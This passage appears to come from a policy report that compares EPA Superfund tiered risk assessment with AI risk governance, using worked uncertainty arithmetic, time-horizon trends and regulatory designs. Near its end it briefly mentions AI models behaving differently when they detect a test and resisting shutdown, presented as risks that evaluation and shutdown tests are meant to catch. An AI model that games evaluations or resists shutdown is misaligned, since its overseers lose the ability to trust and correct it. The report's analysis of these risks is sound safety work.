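Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Under Superfund, by contrast, a responsible party has to give EPA its code and data, most of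 which can go into a public record.

The waste-site equation is short and few people dispute its form, whereas AI analysts can choose between several kinds of model. Fault trees work back from a disaster to its causes, event trees work forward from a first event, and Bayesian networks link causes through conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which suits which risk, but they see some benefit in using several. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. A manager could then choose the better safeguard without knowing which model is right, but couldn't tell from the ranking whether the risk is below a limit.

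### An example with three uncertain factors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.001 events a year, or one in a thousand years, for one kind of AI-assisted attack. Analysts think that 1,000 actors might attempt it, that each makes 0.001 attempts a year, and that an attempt has a 0.01 chance of success:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 events a year

That is one event a century, or ten times the limit. Suppose that each factor is lognormal, with a 90% range from a tenth of its central value to ten times that value. A cautious point estimate with every factor at the top of its range gives 10 events a year. With every factor at the bottom, the estimate is 0.00001 events a year. A screen with inputs this uncertain could not establish whether the model meets the limit.

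If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

1. In powers of ten, the range for each factor extends 1 either way.
2. The range for the product extends √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 either way.
3. Ten to the power 1.73 is about 54, so the 90% range runs from 0.01 ÷ 54 to 0.01 × 54, or about 0.0002 to 0.5 events a year.

The limit of 0.001 is inside that range. A Monte Carlo simulation would give the same answer. Raising the number of draws from 10,000 to 10 million would make the estimates of the range's ends more stable but would not narrow the range.

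The calculation is still useful. It gives about an 83% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit, which may be enough to refuse permission if the developer has to show that the model is safe. The average rate is about 0.19 events a year, 19 times the central estimate, because a few very high possible rates raise it. A first estimate made from central values would therefore err low, when a screening estimate should err high.

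Suppose a study of one factor, the success rate, confirms its central value. The range barely shrinks:

| What analysts know | 90% range, events a year | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor to within ten times | 0.0002 to 0.5 | 83% |
| Success rate to within a factor of two | 0.00036 to 0.28 | 87% |
| Success rate exactly | 0.00039 to 0.26 | 88% |
| All three factors to within a factor of two | 0.003 to 0.03 | 99.9% |

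If a perfect study found a success rate above 2.6%, the regulator could be 95% confident that the risk exceeded the limit. Under the starting assumptions, the chance of this is about one in four. The study would almost never show that the risk was below the limit. To be 95% confident of that, the regulator would need a success rate under about 1 in 26,000. A trial in which nobody succeeded would need about 78,000 participants to show a rate that low, and the novice trial in biology had 153.

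Testing a safeguard is more practical. If a classifier blocked 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall from 83% to 17%. To reach 5%, the classifier would have to block about 99.8%. Testers could support that figure with about 1,600 simulated attacks if none got through. But real attackers adapt, so their attempts may not resemble the simulated ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first 100 failures shape the next attempt.

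The three factors are also probably not independent. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, and cheap help could both attract more attackers and make them more successful. If the estimates of all three factors were too high or too low together, the 90% range would run from 0.00001 to 10 events a year. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models assume independence, seldom with good reason. Replacing that assumption takes a lot of work, because there are 10 pairs to consider with five inputs and 45 with ten.

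### A year's study and a tenfold change

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The growth during a study is then 2 to the power (months ÷ 3.6):

| Length of study | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's own waiting period | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times |

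Slow studies are less of a problem for EPA than for AI policy. EPA's 2025 review of the Hudson assessment could still rely on fishing data mostly from 1991. An AI study that takes a year may describe a model whose time horizon is a tenth as long as the newest model's.

A time horizon ten times as long does not make an AI model ten times as dangerous. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no true scale on which each step represents the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would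 mean horizons grow by a factor of 8 to 13 a year. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend may also be weak evidence about other skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Ability in a biology laboratory could be growing more slowly than ability in software, but even if it took twice as long to double, it would triple during a one-year study.

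Fast growth would also use up a cautious margin. If benchmarks overstate real-world horizons 33-fold, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests, real-world horizons would reach today's benchmark figures after about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam would reply that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which would leave more time than the benchmarks imply.

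The timing problem is smaller for a single model that its developer holds back. That model does not learn new skills during a 90-day review, though people may find better ways to use it. The review's finding goes out of date when someone applies it to a successor or to a rival's model. A 90-day review that also had to cover models released over the following six months would need to allow for horizons almost six times as long as at the start. The experts at the workshop generally preferred to update a risk model when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only on fixed dates. They also worried that risk modellers and evaluators had too few resources to keep up.

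### Who decides, and which mistakes last

Inside a company, the decision can closely resemble Superfund's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve a release. There is a good case for leaving the decision with that team, because its members know the model, control it and can stop it faster than a government agency could. But they also answer to a company that profits from the release, and this developer scored only 10% in the review for its incident escalation procedures.

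*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators take a serious concern to a government body if the company's board or another oversight body fails to deal with it. The company and the evaluators would agree in advance on which government body to use, what would justify going to it and how to share sensitive evidence. This arrangement would provide an accountable decision-maker for one company in one country.

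It would not provide one for the world. Superfund assessors add up the risks from every chemical at a site, and one risk manager is responsible for the total. Nobody does the same across AI developers. If five companies each released a model with a risk of 0.0009 events a year, every model would pass a limit of 0.001, but the combined risk could reach 0.0045. (It would be lower if the same attackers simply chose among the five models.)

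Some AI mistakes are easier to correct than soil contamination. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user or strengthen a classifier within days. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. But a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Loss of control is the worst case, because people would need the control they have lost to correct the mistake. Jackson and colleagues trace the concern about large-scale or irreversible harm to early writing on catastrophic AI risk. If those writers are right, a false pass may leave no second round in which to improve the tiered process.

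### What should hold while analysis continues

Every tiered process needs a rule for what is allowed before it ends. Withholding a model during the study puts most of the burden on the developer and would-be users, while releasing it puts the risk on the public. In the example above, a year of unrestricted use would add 0.01 expected events at the central estimate and 0.19 on average. Unrestricted use during a 75-day study would add about a fifth as much.

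In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in AI capability so that risk prevention could keep up. But he also wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

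Other proposals could bar some training runs until a regulator approved them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies begin by telling the government about planned frontier training runs. They might later have to submit risk assessments and, for particular runs, get approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

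The default can differ between uses of a model. A sensible rule is to allow only uses that the developer can undo. A company could offer a new model to the public with biology questions blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not let people download it or use it to help build a successor. If the study finds little danger, the company lifts the remaining limits.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if it passes without an answer. Ending the limits automatically would reward a developer for supplying evidence slowly, while continuing them automatically would let a slow or hostile reviewer block a model indefinitely, which rivals would have reason to encourage. One option is to keep the limits if the developer withheld evidence and end them if the reviewers were late. Limits on irreversible steps, however, would stay until someone in authority gave written reasons for lifting them.

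### Three designs

Policymakers could copy Superfund's tiers, modify them, or skip them and begin with the fullest analysis.

| Design | What it handles well | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Superfund's tiers unchanged | Weak models and familiar risks, at low cost | False passes, fast change, and exposure during the study |
| Tiers with interim limits and deadlines | Delay, and risks close to the limit | Harmless users whom the limits block; developers outside the law's reach |
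| Full uncertainty analysis from the start | Showing which unknowns matter and how little anyone knows | Speed, cost and routes to harm that nobody has listed |

Superfund's tiers would work unchanged for a model that is plainly weaker than one that has already passed, where the question is a specific misuse and the developer can withdraw access. Requiring a large study of every such model would take evaluators away from more dangerous ones. The tiers fail when a model's estimated risk is near the limit, because EPA lets the analysis grow more complex until it "satisfies decision-making needs" but sets no deadline and no general rule for exposure in the meantime. In the example with three factors, the model could go through every tier and stay in use throughout, with its risk estimate still straddling the limit at the end.

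**Tiers with precautionary interim limits and deadlines** would instead limit the relevant uses as soon as the first screen in the same example gave up to 10 events a year. Evaluators would then have perhaps 75 days to test the classifier, and the regulator would already have said that it will accept a 5% chance of exceeding 0.001. If the tests support a classifier that blocks 99.8% of otherwise successful attacks, the regulator lifts the limits on everything the classifier covers, but it keeps them if the tests support only 99%. Evaluators don't have to establish the number of attackers with certainty, which no 75-day study could do.

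This design fits specific misuse best, because evaluators can name the dangerous uses, restrict them and test the restriction. It is also the hardest to enact, because interim limits visibly burden companies before anyone has shown harm, and companies abroad may not follow them. Terry (2026) reported in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside his own company. Exempting models no more dangerous than ones already assessed, as the European code does, would reduce the burden.

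Touzet and colleagues support full uncertainty analysis from the start. They recommend aiming for the higher levels of a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Level 0 only identifies a hazard. Levels 1 to 3 give worst cases, plausible upper bounds and best estimates. Level 4 gives a single curve of possible losses, and level 5 gives a family of such curves, which shows how much the evidence or the experts disagree. They argue that a high-stakes decision needs this fuller analysis. Starting at the higher levels would also avoid relying on a simple screen that might wrongly pass a dangerous model.

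Experts at the workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with current data, and they shared EPA's worry that a complicated model can look more accurate than it is. In the example, the elaborate analysis and a few lines of arithmetic gave the same range. Full analysis therefore suits slower decisions about a well-documented risk, such as where to set an industry-wide limit for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it would often arrive too late for a decision about a single AI release.

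None of the three suits loss of control very well. Analysts have no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the harm from one false pass could be permanent. Interim limits are the most useful part of the modified tiers, since a developer can isolate a model or restrict its access without first calculating a probability. But a deadline that ends those limits automatically would be hard to defend.

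Older industries handle some of their worst risks with fixed requirements as well as probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found both approaches in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. It requires measurements and tests showing that the hull will stay watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding.

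A comparable rule for AI might require a developer to demonstrate that it can shut down a model that is trying to prevent the shutdown. Engineers can test an aircraft or a hull against well-understood physical laws, but nobody yet understands as well how a large AI model will behave outside the test. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Until that research succeeds, a developer can demonstrate the limits it places around a model, such as cutting its internet access, more convincingly than what the model would do without them.
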